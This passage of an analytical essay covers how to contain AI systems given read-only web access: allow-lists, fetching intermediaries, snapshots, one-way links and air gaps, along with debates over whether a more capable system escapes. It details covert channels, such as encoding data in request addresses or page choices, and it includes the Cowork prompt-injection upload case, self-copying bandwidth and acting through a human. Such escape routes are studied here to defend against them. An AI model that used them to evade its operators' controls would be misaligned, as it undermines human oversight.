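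That is a demanding requirement for large sites. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives a preset list of 71 permitted sites for the coding agent Codex, mostly places where programmers download software. It includes github.com and google.com, where almost anyone can publish. The list also applies only once the agent takes over, and the setup scripts that prepare its working environment beforehand have full internet access.

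A permitted site may also offer more functions than the operators intended. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, must contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its allow-list included them. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an outsider reported that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload a user's other files to a stranger's account on those servers. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Anthropic now thinks of an allow-list entry as a "capability grant", or permission to use everything the site offers, and checks that requests to its servers belong to the user's own session. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's filter also restricts which sites a program can contact but does not otherwise inspect the traffic.

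Many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses, so a request can start at a permitted site and end somewhere else. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives this as one reason for checking the whole address instead of just the site. ChatGPT fetches a page automatically only if a separate web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise it tries another source or warns the user before opening the page.

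This check greatly reduces how much information one request can carry. An address of 8,000 characters can hold a few pages of private text, while a choice among a billion known addresses carries about 30 bits, or fewer than four characters. A system could still spell out a longer message over many requests. The check also blocks most searches on a site's own search page, because the search words usually become part of an address that no crawler has recorded.

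Users may also undo a strict list by approving requests too readily. OpenAI worries that frequent warnings train people to click through them. Anthropic reports that when Claude Code asked for permission at every step, users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention the more requests they received. Most of those requests were probably harmless, but a user who approves nearly everything is unlikely to catch a harmful one.

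### A service that fetches the pages

An intermediary fetches the pages the system requests and returns their contents, so the system needs no direct connection to the web. *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* (Willison, 2026) describes this arrangement in the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code. The code can't reach the internet. It gets software packages through OpenAI's internal relays, and a separate tool fetches selected public addresses.

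Operators can program an intermediary to refuse suspicious addresses, to remove anything the system attaches to a request, and to work without logins. It can also keep copies of pages, so that repeated requests for a page never reach the website. The site's operator usually can't tell which of the intermediary's customers wanted the page, which protects users' privacy. But if the system is deliberately sending a message, the other customers' requests only add noise, which slows the communication without preventing it.

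The pages are still live, so fetching one can raise a public counter or trigger a faulty link. The intermediary also receives every question, and its operators have to keep them confidential. The NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance for the computers that run industrial equipment, warns that an attacker who takes over a device that decrypts traffic for inspection can undermine the protection of everything passing through it.

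Lampson's transitivity rule would allow an intermediary only if the operator trusts it, and that trust may be misplaced. In Anthropic's products, the widely used isolation software proved dependable, but a filter the company had written itself failed in the Cowork case. A new intermediary built by an operator would probably also be more likely to fail than widely used software.

### A stored copy

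To stop a program from signaling by opening a file, Lampson proposed letting it read a copy, so that nobody outside could tell it was reading. A snapshot applies the same idea to the web, with the operators copying pages in advance for the AI system to read. A website's log then shows a visit from the copying program, but not whether the AI system ever opened the page.

The system must not influence the copying. If it could nominate ten pages out of a million for next week's copy, its choice would carry about 178 bits of information, which the copying program would send out by visiting those pages. Operators can prevent this by copying the same sites on the same schedule whatever the system is working on. They should also keep the snapshot on a machine that no outside program uses, since Mullen's two programs communicated just by reading the same file.

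OpenAI offers some organisations a version of this design. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a setting that has ChatGPT search pages OpenAI has already stored, without contacting a live search provider. OpenAI still handles the question, but the websites don't receive it.

Users lose a good deal of coverage with this setting. Pages may be missing, incomplete or out of date, especially on small sites and on sites that block crawlers or require a login. OpenAI doesn't promise to refresh a page by any particular time, and the results may not show when it stored the page. It recommends live search for the latest information, and other sources for proving what a page said on a given day.

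Stored pages can also contain malicious instructions. A model that follows them can't leak data by requesting a page, but it can still give its user a distorted answer. Operators have time to scan a snapshot before the system reads it, but most published defences have failed against attacks adapted to them, which suggests that scanning would miss some malicious instructions.

### A one-way link

Someone still has to get the snapshot onto the system's machine, and an ordinary network cable carries data in both directions. A one-way link, or data diode, carries data in only one direction. A common type is an optical fibre with a light source at the sending end and only a light sensor at the receiving end. NIST's glossary entry for *unidirectional gateway* describes hardware that is "physically unable to send any information at all back to the source network", together with software that replicates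 databases.

The replication is necessary because web browsing doesn't work over a one-way link. The AI system can't send a GET request or report that a file arrived damaged. An outside computer has to send material without receiving a request, usually with some repetition so the receiver can correct errors.

A firewall, which filters what passes between networks, can also block traffic in one direction. But it relies on software, and *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) points out that an attacker who finds a flaw in that software could change the firewall's rules. The NCSC adds that a mistake in the settings can't restore two-way traffic through a diode.

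A diode's guarantees depend on which way it points. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* draws on two standard models of computer security. Under the Bell-LaPadula model, a system that can't send information out keeps its secrets even if an attacker has taken it over. Under the Biba model, less trustworthy systems can't corrupt a system that receives nothing from them. A diode that only lets data flow into an AI system can therefore keep secrets in, but it doesn't keep bad material out.

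Industrial sites usually want the opposite arrangement. The NCSC advises them to allow only outbound traffic where possible, so that a waterworks could publish its pressure readings without outsiders being able to send it commands. An operator who copied that design for an AI system would install the diode backwards, letting the system send data out but not receive any. The agency does suggest diodes that only let data in for some isolated networks, such as one that collects activity logs for security monitoring.

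According to the NCSC, a diode ensures only the direction in which data flows. For its most demanding designs, the agency also expects hardware to verify the structure of untrusted material before any software on the protected side handles it. Hardware can confirm that a file has the right format, but not that a language model won't treat a sentence in the file as an instruction. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the agency now describes the whole transfer as a pipeline of checks that gradually builds confidence in the data. The article gives AI's ability to discover weaknesses as one reason for the update.

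The system's answers also need a way out. Operators could add a second diode pointing outwards, but the NCSC advises against using a pair of diodes with software on the protected side to coordinate them. Together, the two links can allow two-way communication. If a program outside automatically fetched every page the system's answers mentioned, the operators would have restored live web access.

Information can also get out through a screen that a person reads, though more slowly. GCSB's *Diodes* (2025), part of the New Zealand government's security manual, explains that separate paths for incoming and outgoing data make it much harder for an attacker to break in and take information out by the same route. It also recommends monitoring how much data crosses each diode, since a sudden change may indicate an attack. Monitoring would help against a system that smuggles out files, but not against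 one that gives a false "yes", because a false answer need not change the amount of data.

Diodes are also part of plans for protecting AI models from theft. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centers for running trained models, with one-way links and strict internal partitions, to withstand attacks by the most capable hostile states. RAND believes they can be built today with proven technology. The proposal mainly aims to keep attackers from stealing or manipulating a model, but the same defenses should also make it hard for a model to copy itself out.

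### No connection

An air-gapped system has no network connection. People still have to bring it data by hand, usually on a disk or memory stick, so in practice it reads a snapshot.

*Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) describes an air gap as a connection that opens on a schedule, whenever someone carries something across. Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear site, reached its target network on removable media. The defender decides how often to carry media in. Changing from weekly to monthly deliveries would cut the openings from 52 a year to 12, but the system would then work from material up to a month old.

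An air gap is also hard to maintain. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, warn that developers may create unplanned connections to get around technical problems, and that a program might send radio signals by varying what it computes. Shielding against those signals exists, but its main user is the military. *Guillotine* (2025), which describes a way to isolate dangerous models, proposes last resorts such as machinery that physically disconnects the network cables, or flooding the data centre.

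### The designs compared

The table compares the designs by what can happen at each stage of a read, assuming the operators have set up each one correctly.

| Design | Does reading reveal anything? | Can reading change anything outside? | What comes in? | What do answers do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live read-only link | Yes, to the sites and to networks along the way | Yes, from view counts to deletions | Anything on the open web | People may act on them |
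| Allow-list | Yes, mainly to the listed sites | Yes, on the listed sites | Anything on the listed sites, including strangers' posts | People may act on them |
| Intermediary | Yes, to the intermediary and partly to the sites | Yes, though usually without a login | Any page the intermediary agrees to fetch | People may act on them |
| Snapshot | Only to whoever runs the copy | No, but the earlier copying can | Older pages, possibly with hidden instructions | People may act on them |
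| Inward one-way link | Not to the outside | No | Whatever the operators send | People may act on them |
| No connection | Not to the outside | No | Whatever people carry in | People may act on them |

The biggest change comes with the snapshot, because from then on the system's choice of what to read no longer reaches a live website.

The last column is the same for every design because each one has to give answers to somebody, and people can act on an answer even if it's only a word or two long.

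### Last week's news

A food importer asks its research assistant which ports closed last week because of strikes and whether they have reopened. The assistant also has access to the company's shipping plans.

With a live read-only link, the assistant runs several searches and opens 60 news articles. One of them, from Tuesday night, reports that a port has reopened, so the answer is up to date. But the search provider and the news sites now have records of what the assistant looked for, and anyone who could combine those records might work out which routes the company uses. If the assistant was free to choose among 20,000 articles, its 60 choices could carry up to about 860 bits of information. A malicious page might also cause it to put part of the shipping plans in the address of its next request.

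In a stricter version, the operators copy those 20,000 articles from the 40 news sites every Sunday night. At 10 kilobytes of text each, the articles take up only 200 megabytes. The assistant reads them from the company's own disk, and the news sites can't tell which ones it opens because the copying program fetches them all, whatever the question. A malicious page can no longer get the shipping plans out through a web request, but it could still make the assistant leave a port off the list.

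The snapshot covers all of last week, so the assistant can identify the closures, but the snapshot won't show that a port reopened on Tuesday. The assistant should say that its information ends on Sunday. An employee can then check the current status in her own browser, or paste a newer article into the conversation, as OpenAI suggests when a page is missing from its stored copy.

Copying the sites every night would reduce the average age of the snapshot from three and a half days to 12 hours. If the list of sites stayed fixed, this would not reveal any more about what the assistant reads, but the operators would have less time to screen each copy. For this importer, a nightly snapshot and a quick check by an employee would probably work better than a live link, but the snapshot would be too old for a trader who needs to react to a strike within minutes.

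### What Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy recommended

Babcock and colleagues wrote in 2016 about testing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. Developers need to test whether such a system is safe, but the tests may themselves be dangerous. Babcock and colleagues therefore wanted a container that would stay secure even if the system turned out to be much more intelligent than its developers expected.

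Babcock and colleagues listed several requirements besides blocking unplanned channels. The system must not be able to edit the logs of its own behaviour or remove its tripwires, which are automatic checks that shut it down if something looks wrong. Developers should be able to repeat a run exactly and restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards, and simultaneous tests must not be able to communicate. An air gap reduces the number of channels but doesn't protect the test records or the hardware. Babcock and colleagues knew of no software that met all the requirements.

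They mainly recommended nesting several kinds of isolation, with tripwires to detect a system that gets through one of them. If a system had a 1 in 20 chance of getting through each of three independent layers, it would have a 1 in 8,000 chance of getting through all three. The layers are not independent if they share a weakness, so *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), a longer paper by the same researchers, recommends combining different types of tools. Every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they examined had had a critical flaw discovered in the previous two years.

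Both papers sort containment by how much it burdens developers. Light containment, such as firewalls and ordinary sandboxes, adds little burden. Medium containment causes noticeable inconvenience, for example by preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment severely limits the system's usefulness, for example by allowing it to give only a handful of yes-or-no answers. Babcock and colleagues expected competing developers to reject heavy containment because it would make them fall behind. An allow-list is light containment, while a one-way link is probably medium, since the 2017 paper puts specialised hardware in that group.

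The 2017 paper also advises withholding anything that might help a system escape, including personal details about the researchers, books on psychology and negotiation, and manuals for its own hardware and software. Read-only web access would supply most of this. The paper treats withholding it as practical because developers control everything a contained system learns from. That is no longer a good assumption, since today's language models learn from enormous amounts of web text before they are contained. A carefully chosen snapshot can still keep a model from learning new facts, such as who is on duty tonight, but it can't remove the general knowledge of persuasion or hacking that the model already has.

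Babcock and colleagues saw containment as a temporary way to keep testing safe while researchers worked out how to build systems that learn human values and accept correction.

### How Anthropic isolates its models

Anthropic's current rules resemble much of that advice. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which the company published after its models reached real computer systems during tests, sets out how Anthropic and its outside evaluators should test models for hacking ability. By default, each test runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox may connect only to the service that runs the model, and the access keys for that service stay outside the sandbox. Evaluators must verify the configuration before every evaluation. A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends any run that goes beyond its permitted scope. Anthropic's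 own computing clusters also block all outbound traffic by default.

Anthropic acknowledges that it used to rely largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. Even the new default includes, in effect, an allow-list with one entry. In the Cowork case, files got out through a connection to Anthropic's own service, so evaluators still need to check what each request does as well as where it goes.

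Products for customers have looser isolation because they have to be useful. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files but write only in its working folder, and it blocks network access unless the user permits it. The sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders its user has shared, which the user can make read-only. The virtual machine also kept customers' security software from seeing what happened inside it. Anthropic now lets administrators export activity logs afterwards, but says this is not the same as live monitoring.

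For hacking tests, Anthropic also wants evaluators to use the model to look for weaknesses in the sandbox before the real test. The model first studies the configuration and then tries to escape under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The evaluators instruct it to stop and report if it succeeds.

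## Whether a more capable system must find a gap

When Anthropic has a model look for weaknesses in its own sandbox before a hacking test, the model may miss some that a later model would find. Critics of containment go further and argue that a system far more capable than its designers would escape any box they built.

### The argument from superior ability

The philosopher David Chalmers considered developing advanced AI inside a simulated world designed to let nothing out. He concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would, though he expected containment to work better on earlier, weaker systems. People have to observe a system to get any use from it, and what they observe can affect what they do. Even a system that never communicated with anyone could look for hints about its makers in how they built its world.

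The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed a stricter confinement protocol in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), but suggested only that it might delay the harm. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI by any method.

On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI can misuse any channel through which it affects the world. This version doesn't need a hidden gap, because the channel that makes the system useful is already a way out. The version about hidden gaps has four premises:

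1. Every real containment scheme has gaps that its designers have not listed.
2. A more capable system finds more of those gaps.
3. One gap is enough.
4. The system has a reason to look.

If all four are true, a capable enough system will probably get out eventually. Good evidence supports the first two for ordinary software, but none of the four holds for every design.

### How many gaps there are, and who finds them

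Babcock and colleagues found that every major sandboxing product they examined had recently had a critical flaw, which supports the first premise. But the number of gaps varies with the design. A kernel is the core program that controls what other programs on a computer can do. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, compares ordinary operating-system kernels with microkernels, which do as little as possible and leave the rest to separate programs. An ordinary kernel typically has about a thousand times as much code as a microkernel, which gives an attacker far more places to look for flaws. Small size alone doesn't guarantee safety, since several commercial systems built on microkernels have had critical flaws.

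Recent evidence from AI supports the second premise. Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model, whose abilities it called a substantial leap, to search real software for security flaws. Over 99% of the flaws the model found were still unpatched when the company described the work, so it had evidently found many that earlier searchers had missed.

The same model found much less in curl, a widely used program for fetching data over the internet. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), a report on the project's blog, describes one confirmed vulnerability, of low severity, and about twenty ordinary bugs, with barely any false alarms. The developers have been fixing the bugs they agree with.

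This is only one program, and a flaw in curl would not necessarily let a system escape containment. Still, the result suggests that a much better searcher may find little in code that people have already examined closely. It also shows that defenders can use the same searcher, which gives them an advantage if they can search before the contained system does. But the unpatched 99% suggests that finding flaws is now much faster than fixing them.

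### Whether one gap is enough

Whether one gap is enough depends on what the system needs to send and how long it has. A gap that lets a system send a message may be too slow for sending a copy of itself. Suppose a model takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and finds a covert channel that carries 1 bit per second. Copying itself out would take about 250,000 years. A short plea for help would fit into 5,000 bits, which 500 page requests can carry, and the same channel could send it in less than an hour and a half.

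Some escapes also require several gaps in a row. A system might get out of its sandbox but still be on a machine with no network connection, or it might set off a tripwire on the way. The third premise is most plausible for a design with a single layer, which Anthropic acknowledges it used to rely on for its tests.

### Whether the system has a reason to look

Babcock and colleagues argue that some goal systems would give an AI a reason to tamper with its confinement. The goal can be an ordinary task, as it was for the coding agents that looked up published fixes and in some of the 2026 incidents.

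Other designs try to remove the system's reason to exploit a gap. A counterfactual oracle, for example, gets no reward for persuading the person who reads its answer. Nobody has shown that such a design would reliably give a very capable system the intended goals, so the fourth premise remains uncertain.

Yampolskiy deals with this uncertainty by studying the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He compares this to cryptography, where designers also plan for the worst attacker, and expects that advancing technology will eventually force people to face the hardest case. Planning for the worst case is a sensible way to design containment, but an operator can't use it to estimate how likely a particular system is to attempt an escape.

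### A toy calculation

Suppose a scheme has *n* gaps and the system has a probability *p* of finding each one. If the discoveries are independent, meaning that finding one gap doesn't make finding another any more or less likely, the system misses all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Its chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a system has an independent 5% chance of finding each of 20 gaps, its chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With only two gaps, it is about 10%. The table also shows the results for a weaker and a stronger searcher.

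| Number of gaps | 0.5% chance for each | 5% chance for each | 20% chance for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 64% | 99% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% | 36% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The critics can point to the first two rows, where a more capable system does better against the same scheme. If *p* keeps rising, the system will soon find gaps even if only two remain. But the defenders can use the columns to show that closing 18 of the 20 gaps reduces the risk about as much as making the system ten times worse at finding each one, and that better searching makes no difference when there are no gaps.

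Real discoveries are unlikely to be independent. At one extreme, the same insight might reveal all 20 gaps, so the system finds all of them or none. If it has a 5% chance of having that insight, its chance of finding at least one gap is 5%, not 64%, even though its chance of finding each gap is still 5%.

Dependence can also make escape more likely. A system that gets through one gap may find documentation describing the rest of the container. If an escape requires any two of the 20 gaps, the chance under the original assumptions falls to about 26%, but it rises again if finding the first gap makes the second easier to find.

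If a read-only setup has two gaps and each run has a 10% chance of finding at least one, 30 independent runs would together have about a 95% chance of doing so. But identical copies of a model tend to overlook the same things, so 30 runs of one model may raise that chance much less than 30 runs of different models. Designers also usually close the easy gaps first, so the ones that remain aren't a random selection. The percentages here illustrate the argument and aren't estimates for a real system.

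### The proof that no program can predict all harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) avoids these uncertain numbers by offering a mathematical proof. It treats a superintelligent machine as a program *R* that takes in data *D* about the state of the world and acts on the result. To contain it, operators would need a procedure, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always finishes and correctly reports whether running *R* on *D* will harm people. A second procedure would allow the run only if it would not harm people.

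The proof builds on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program with a given input will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, a programmer could write another program that obtained the prediction about itself and did the opposite. It would run forever if the prediction was "finishes" and finish if the prediction was "runs forever", so the prediction would be wrong in both cases.

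Alfonseca and colleagues take any program *T* with any input *I*, and build a new program called HaltHarm with two steps:

1. Run *T* on *I*.
2. Harm people.

*T* only computes, so the first step hurts nobody. If *T* never finishes, the program never reaches the second step. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when *T* finishes. Anyone with a working Harm procedure could apply it to HaltHarm to find out whether *T* finishes, for any *T* and any *I*. Turing proved this is impossible, so the Harm procedure can't exist.

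For example, *T* might go through the even numbers above 2 and stop if it finds one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. Mathematicians have asked since 1742 whether such a number exists. The checker would have to answer their question to predict whether this version of HaltHarm is dangerous.

### What the proof leaves open

An operator who came across that program could refuse to run it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if a control strategy blocks it when it would do harm and lets it act when it wouldn't. A checker that approves only programs it can prove harmless will never approve a harmful one, as long as its proofs are sound, but it doesn't meet this definition because it also blocks some harmless programs. Burying the computers in concrete doesn't meet it either, because that blocks everything.

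The theorem also concerns a single method that works for all programs, so it doesn't rule out proving that one particular program is safe. Yampolskiy, who is pessimistic about controlling AI in general, notes in *On Controllability of AI* that people can verify a simple tic-tac-toe program by reading its source code, and he calls such a program fully controllable.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty using busy beavers, the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. No general method can identify them all, and in 2021 nobody had identified the one with five internal states. An online collaboration did so in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, so a problem with no general solution can still have provable answers in particular cases.

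The proof doesn't depend on intelligence either, since HaltHarm has only two steps and requires none. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that nobody can prove in general that a smartphone app won't start a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They add that it isn't obvious whether the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. That may be right, but it is separate from the theorem, which applies equally to weak and strong systems.

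The proof itself relies on containment, because it assumes that *T* can't hurt anyone while it runs in isolation from the outside world. It also assumes that the language of *R* includes an operation that harms people. If operators could remove every such operation, no program in the box could do harm, and the harm question would be easy to answer for all of them. They would then have to show that the box has no such operations left.

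Alfonseca and colleagues have a reasonable reply to some of this. Engineers can verify only restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but a superintelligence that helped with epidemics or climate change would need information about the whole world. A cautious checker would probably reject any such system, leaving operators with nothing to run. The reply is much weaker if engineers verify the container instead, since they don't have to predict what the system inside will do.

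### Noninterference

To verify a container, engineers need an exact definition of what it should prevent. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced one called noninterference. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) explains that one party doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees.

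For an AI system and an outsider who share a computer, let α be any sequence of actions by everyone on the machine. Let *a* be something the outsider then does to look for an effect, and let see(α, *a*) be the result. Finally, let purge(α) be the same sequence with all the AI system's actions deleted. The system doesn't interfere with the outsider if

see(α, *a*) = see(purge(α), *a*)

for every α and every *a*. In other words, the outsider always sees what she would have seen if the system had done nothing.

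A system that allows Lampson's file trick fails this test. If we delete the step where the confined program opens the file, its accomplice can write to the file instead of getting an error, so the two results differ. Lampson's remedy is to make a separate copy of the file, which lets the accomplice write in both cases.

A live read-only web connection fails in the same way, because a public view counter might show 501 if the system requests the page and 500 if it doesn't. Careful engineering by the operator cannot make this connection satisfy noninterference. A snapshot or a one-way link that only carries data in could satisfy it, because noninterference allows the outside world to influence the system but not the reverse.

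Nobody can check every possible sequence of actions one at a time. Rushby therefore presents a version of Goguen and Meseguer's "unwinding theorem", which replaces sequences with single steps. The first task is to group together all states of the machine that look the same to the outsider. Engineers then have to prove three things:

- If two states look the same to her, any action she takes gives the same result in both.
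- If two states look the same to her, they still look the same after any one action has taken place in both.
- An action by the AI system leaves the machine looking the same to her as before.

If these hold for every single step, they hold for sequences of any length, because each additional step preserves what the previous ones established.

The system's answers still have to get out. Rushby extends the definition to allow information to pass only through a named intermediary. In his main example, a message may leave a secure network only through an encryption device or through a bypass for the address lines. An operator could similarly require everything the AI system sends out to pass through a particular person. A proof could then show that no other route exists, but it couldn't show what that person will do after reading an answer. Rushby treats what the intermediaries must do as a separate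 problem.

### A kernel with a proof

Lampson doubted that anyone had a rigorous way to find every channel in a moderately complex system. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues later did this for one kind of channel in one small kernel. They gave a computer-checked proof of a form of noninterference for seL4, a microkernel with 8,830 lines of C code. The kernel divides a machine into partitions, and whoever sets it up decides which partitions may send information to which others.

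The proof assumes that every program that runs after start-up is malicious, that these programs work together and know the kernel's entire code and configuration, and that they may try any instructions or requests they like. It doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is. If its assumptions hold, even a superintelligence can't find a sequence of requests that everyone else overlooked, because the proof covers every sequence.

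Murray and colleagues found no leak that required them to change the kernel's code, but they did identify features that operators must not allow between partitions. Experts already knew about most of these, but some were less obvious. For example, deleting a permission in one partition could have effects visible in another.

The proof builds on an earlier one, which alone took about 25 person-years and shows that the C code does what its specification describes. According to *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), seL4's proofs now run to roughly 200,000 lines, or about 23 for every line of C. The paper presents AutoReal, a system that uses language models to help write such proofs, so better AI may make it easier both to build verified containers and to break ordinary ones.

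### What the proof assumes

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The proofs assume that the hardware works as its makers describe and that nobody has tampered with it. They take about 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors on trust, along with about 1,200 lines that start the kernel up. They also assume that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory. The page warns that proofs about information flow "can never be absolute", because they cover only the channels that the mathematical model includes.

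The model leaves out timing. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes an attempt to add it. Programs that share a processor's fast memory can affect one another's speed, much as in Mullen's demonstration on Multics. To prevent this, the kernel must either give each program its own share of that memory or erase the traces when it switches between programs, and then wait until a fixed time before starting the next one.

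Tests on common processors found that none had all the instructions this requires, so the kernel couldn't close some timing channels. A research processor now provides the missing features, and Sison's group is working on a proof that seL4 uses them correctly. The group is also still proving some of the behavior that programmers would expect from seL4's manual.

The seL4 noninterference proof covers a single processor with no devices that access memory on their own. Large AI models run on many chips that do access memory this way, so the proof would not apply to one placed in a seL4 partition. A verified kernel could more plausibly run the filter between the model and the outside world.

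The verification also depends on people to set up the partitions correctly, keep intruders away from the machine and resist being talked into changing the settings. A superintelligence might also understand the hardware better than its makers do. The critics' first premise therefore still partly applies to a verified kernel, but the gaps would have to be in the assumptions behind the verification, and checking a short list of those is much easier than searching thousands of lines of code.

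### Ability does not create a channel

Defenders base their main reply on the row of zeros in the toy calculation. Intelligence helps a system notice and use a channel, but it can't make an observer see something that never reaches her, so an argument can't persuade a gatekeeper who never reads it.

Critics can answer that real machines affect their surroundings in more ways than anybody has listed. Yampolskiy, in *The AI containment problem*, gives the example of a system that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. This works only if a person or microphone is close enough to pick up the sound. Engineers could prevent it by running the fan at a constant speed, but only if they anticipated the problem.

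A more capable system doesn't necessarily find a gap, because a particular design may not have one that matters. But operators can rarely be sure of that, and the more capable the system is, the more reason they have to worry about physical effects they haven't listed. The reply is strongest for a bare machine with a few well-understood connections. It offers little reassurance about a system with a live web link, which is already known to be a channel.

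### Barriers that buy time

Containment can be worth having even if it is imperfect. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) compares it to the safety systems of a nuclear power plant and proposes four levels of defense: building the AI to fail safely, limiting and monitoring its abilities, isolating it from the outside world, and preparing ways to stop it if it gets out.

Turchin counts about 30 measures and supposes that each has a 90% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 30 fail is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so even very poor barriers would together make a fairly good one.

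This is the toy calculation in reverse, and it has the same weakness. Both sides' arguments need events to be fairly independent, whether those events are finding gaps, for the critics, or barriers failing, for the defenders. If one insight defeats every measure, or all the measures depend on the same careless administrator, the chance of total failure could be close to 90%.

Monitoring may be especially useful early on. Turchin argues that a system can't hide its plans until it has decided to, and that a monitor might detect this decision while it is still visible. The window could be as short as a millisecond, and people can't read most of what happens inside a neural network, so he recommends designs whose reasoning is easier to follow.

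Turchin also recommends using a dangerous system as little as possible. If each use has a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster is about 90% over 1,000 uses and about 37% over 10,000. A research assistant that answers questions all day would reach 10,000 uses quickly, while a system that people consult only on a few important problems might never reach that many.

He expects such measures to work for AI at around human level but not for a superintelligence, and thinks people should use them to keep a superintelligence from developing. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy also considers secure long-term confinement unlikely, but hopes his protocol will give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution. His *On Controllability of AI* is stricter and says that there is no such thing as partial safety where human extinction is possible.

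That last claim is too strong for a single decision, since a 4% risk is better than a 90% one. It makes more sense over a long period. A risk of 1% a year adds up to about 50% over 70 years, so a delay helps only if somebody uses it to reduce the risk further. Turchin also warns that confidence in a good container could encourage its owners to run more dangerous experiments.

### Whether oracles are easier to check

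*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* concedes that oracles aren't particularly safe but calls them "strictly safer than general AIs". This seems right as far as permissions go, because an otherwise identical system with more permissions could do anything to a reader that an oracle can. In practice, the oracle might not be safer if people trusted it more and checked its answers less.

*In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* argues that a restriction to oracles would also be easier to enforce. Its proposed rule is that advanced AI may do nothing except put pixels on a screen. Outside auditors have at least a chance of checking compliance with that rule, whereas nobody has a clear test of whether an agent acting in the world is having too much impact. A rogue employee would probably also find it harder to turn an oracle into an unrestricted agent than to remove the limits from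 an existing agent.

In his post, Steve assumes that researchers have already learned to build oracles that answer honestly. He noted in 2022 that the post has errors and no longer reflects his thinking. One reader objected that a system can't change pixels without also changing the voltages in its circuits and the brain of the person looking at the screen. Another pointed out that keeping a human technically involved may make little practical difference, for example if the person approves whatever the system suggests.

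A system with read-only web access doesn't meet Steve's rule, because each request it sends is output that bypasses the screen. He wrote in the discussion that an oracle would probably have no internet connection. An auditor could confirm fairly easily that a machine has no outgoing cable, but to confirm that a live connection is read-only, she would need to know what every website does with every request.

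### A sealed system is of little use

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a contained AI can act through people even if its containment has no hidden gaps. On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site, they imagine an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice. People hope it will produce miraculous new technology through her, but to build that technology, Alice has to carry out many steps that she doesn't fully understand. They write that she then serves as the AI's arms and legs. The containment therefore stops keeping the operators safe as soon as they start to get what they wanted from the system.

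The argument is persuasive for inventions that nobody can check, but some useful answers can be checked without trusting their source. For example, an isolated AI could write a proof about the seL4 operating system kernel, and a separate program could confirm that each step is valid. The operators could then keep the result and discard the proof without reading it. They would still have to check that the theorem means what they think it means.

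Turchin thinks a very well isolated AI would be good for little beyond abstract mathematics. A proof about a kernel has practical uses, but most of what people want from AI isn't a proof. No small program can confirm that a new drug is safe or that a business plan will work. People can test these things in other ways, but the tests are slow and may miss a danger that the system has deliberately hidden.

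Competition makes developers less willing to accept these limits. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AI with access to email and the web makes more money, and that a company which tightly constrained its AI would leave the future to a more reckless rival. Turchin estimates that building a full containment system could take hundreds or thousands of people several years and cost billions of dollars. The system would restrict only the developers who used it, which could help careless ones get ahead.

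In his defense of oracles, Steve replied that society will have to solve this problem anyway. However good the safe designs become, somebody will always be able to build something more powerful and less safe, so people will eventually have to agree to stop. He thought the oracle stage would be a good place to stop because the rule is simple and people could ask the oracle what to do next.

Readers doubted that such an agreement would hold. In high-frequency trading, a firm that waits for a human to approve each decision loses to one that doesn't. A company that has gained from each upgrade will also argue that the next one doesn't break the rule. These pressures make it more likely that developers will open a gap themselves, but they don't show that a contained system must find one.

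Read-only access is under the same pressure. A food importer whose assistant has only Sunday's snapshot has good reason to switch to a live connection if a competitor's assistant already reads live news.

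## What happened when AI models were given read-only web access

In 2021, OpenAI trained a language model called WebGPT to answer questions by searching the live web. WebGPT could follow existing links but could not fill in forms, so its access was nearly read-only. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were running far more capable agents on the web, some of which did more than read.

### How WebGPT read the web

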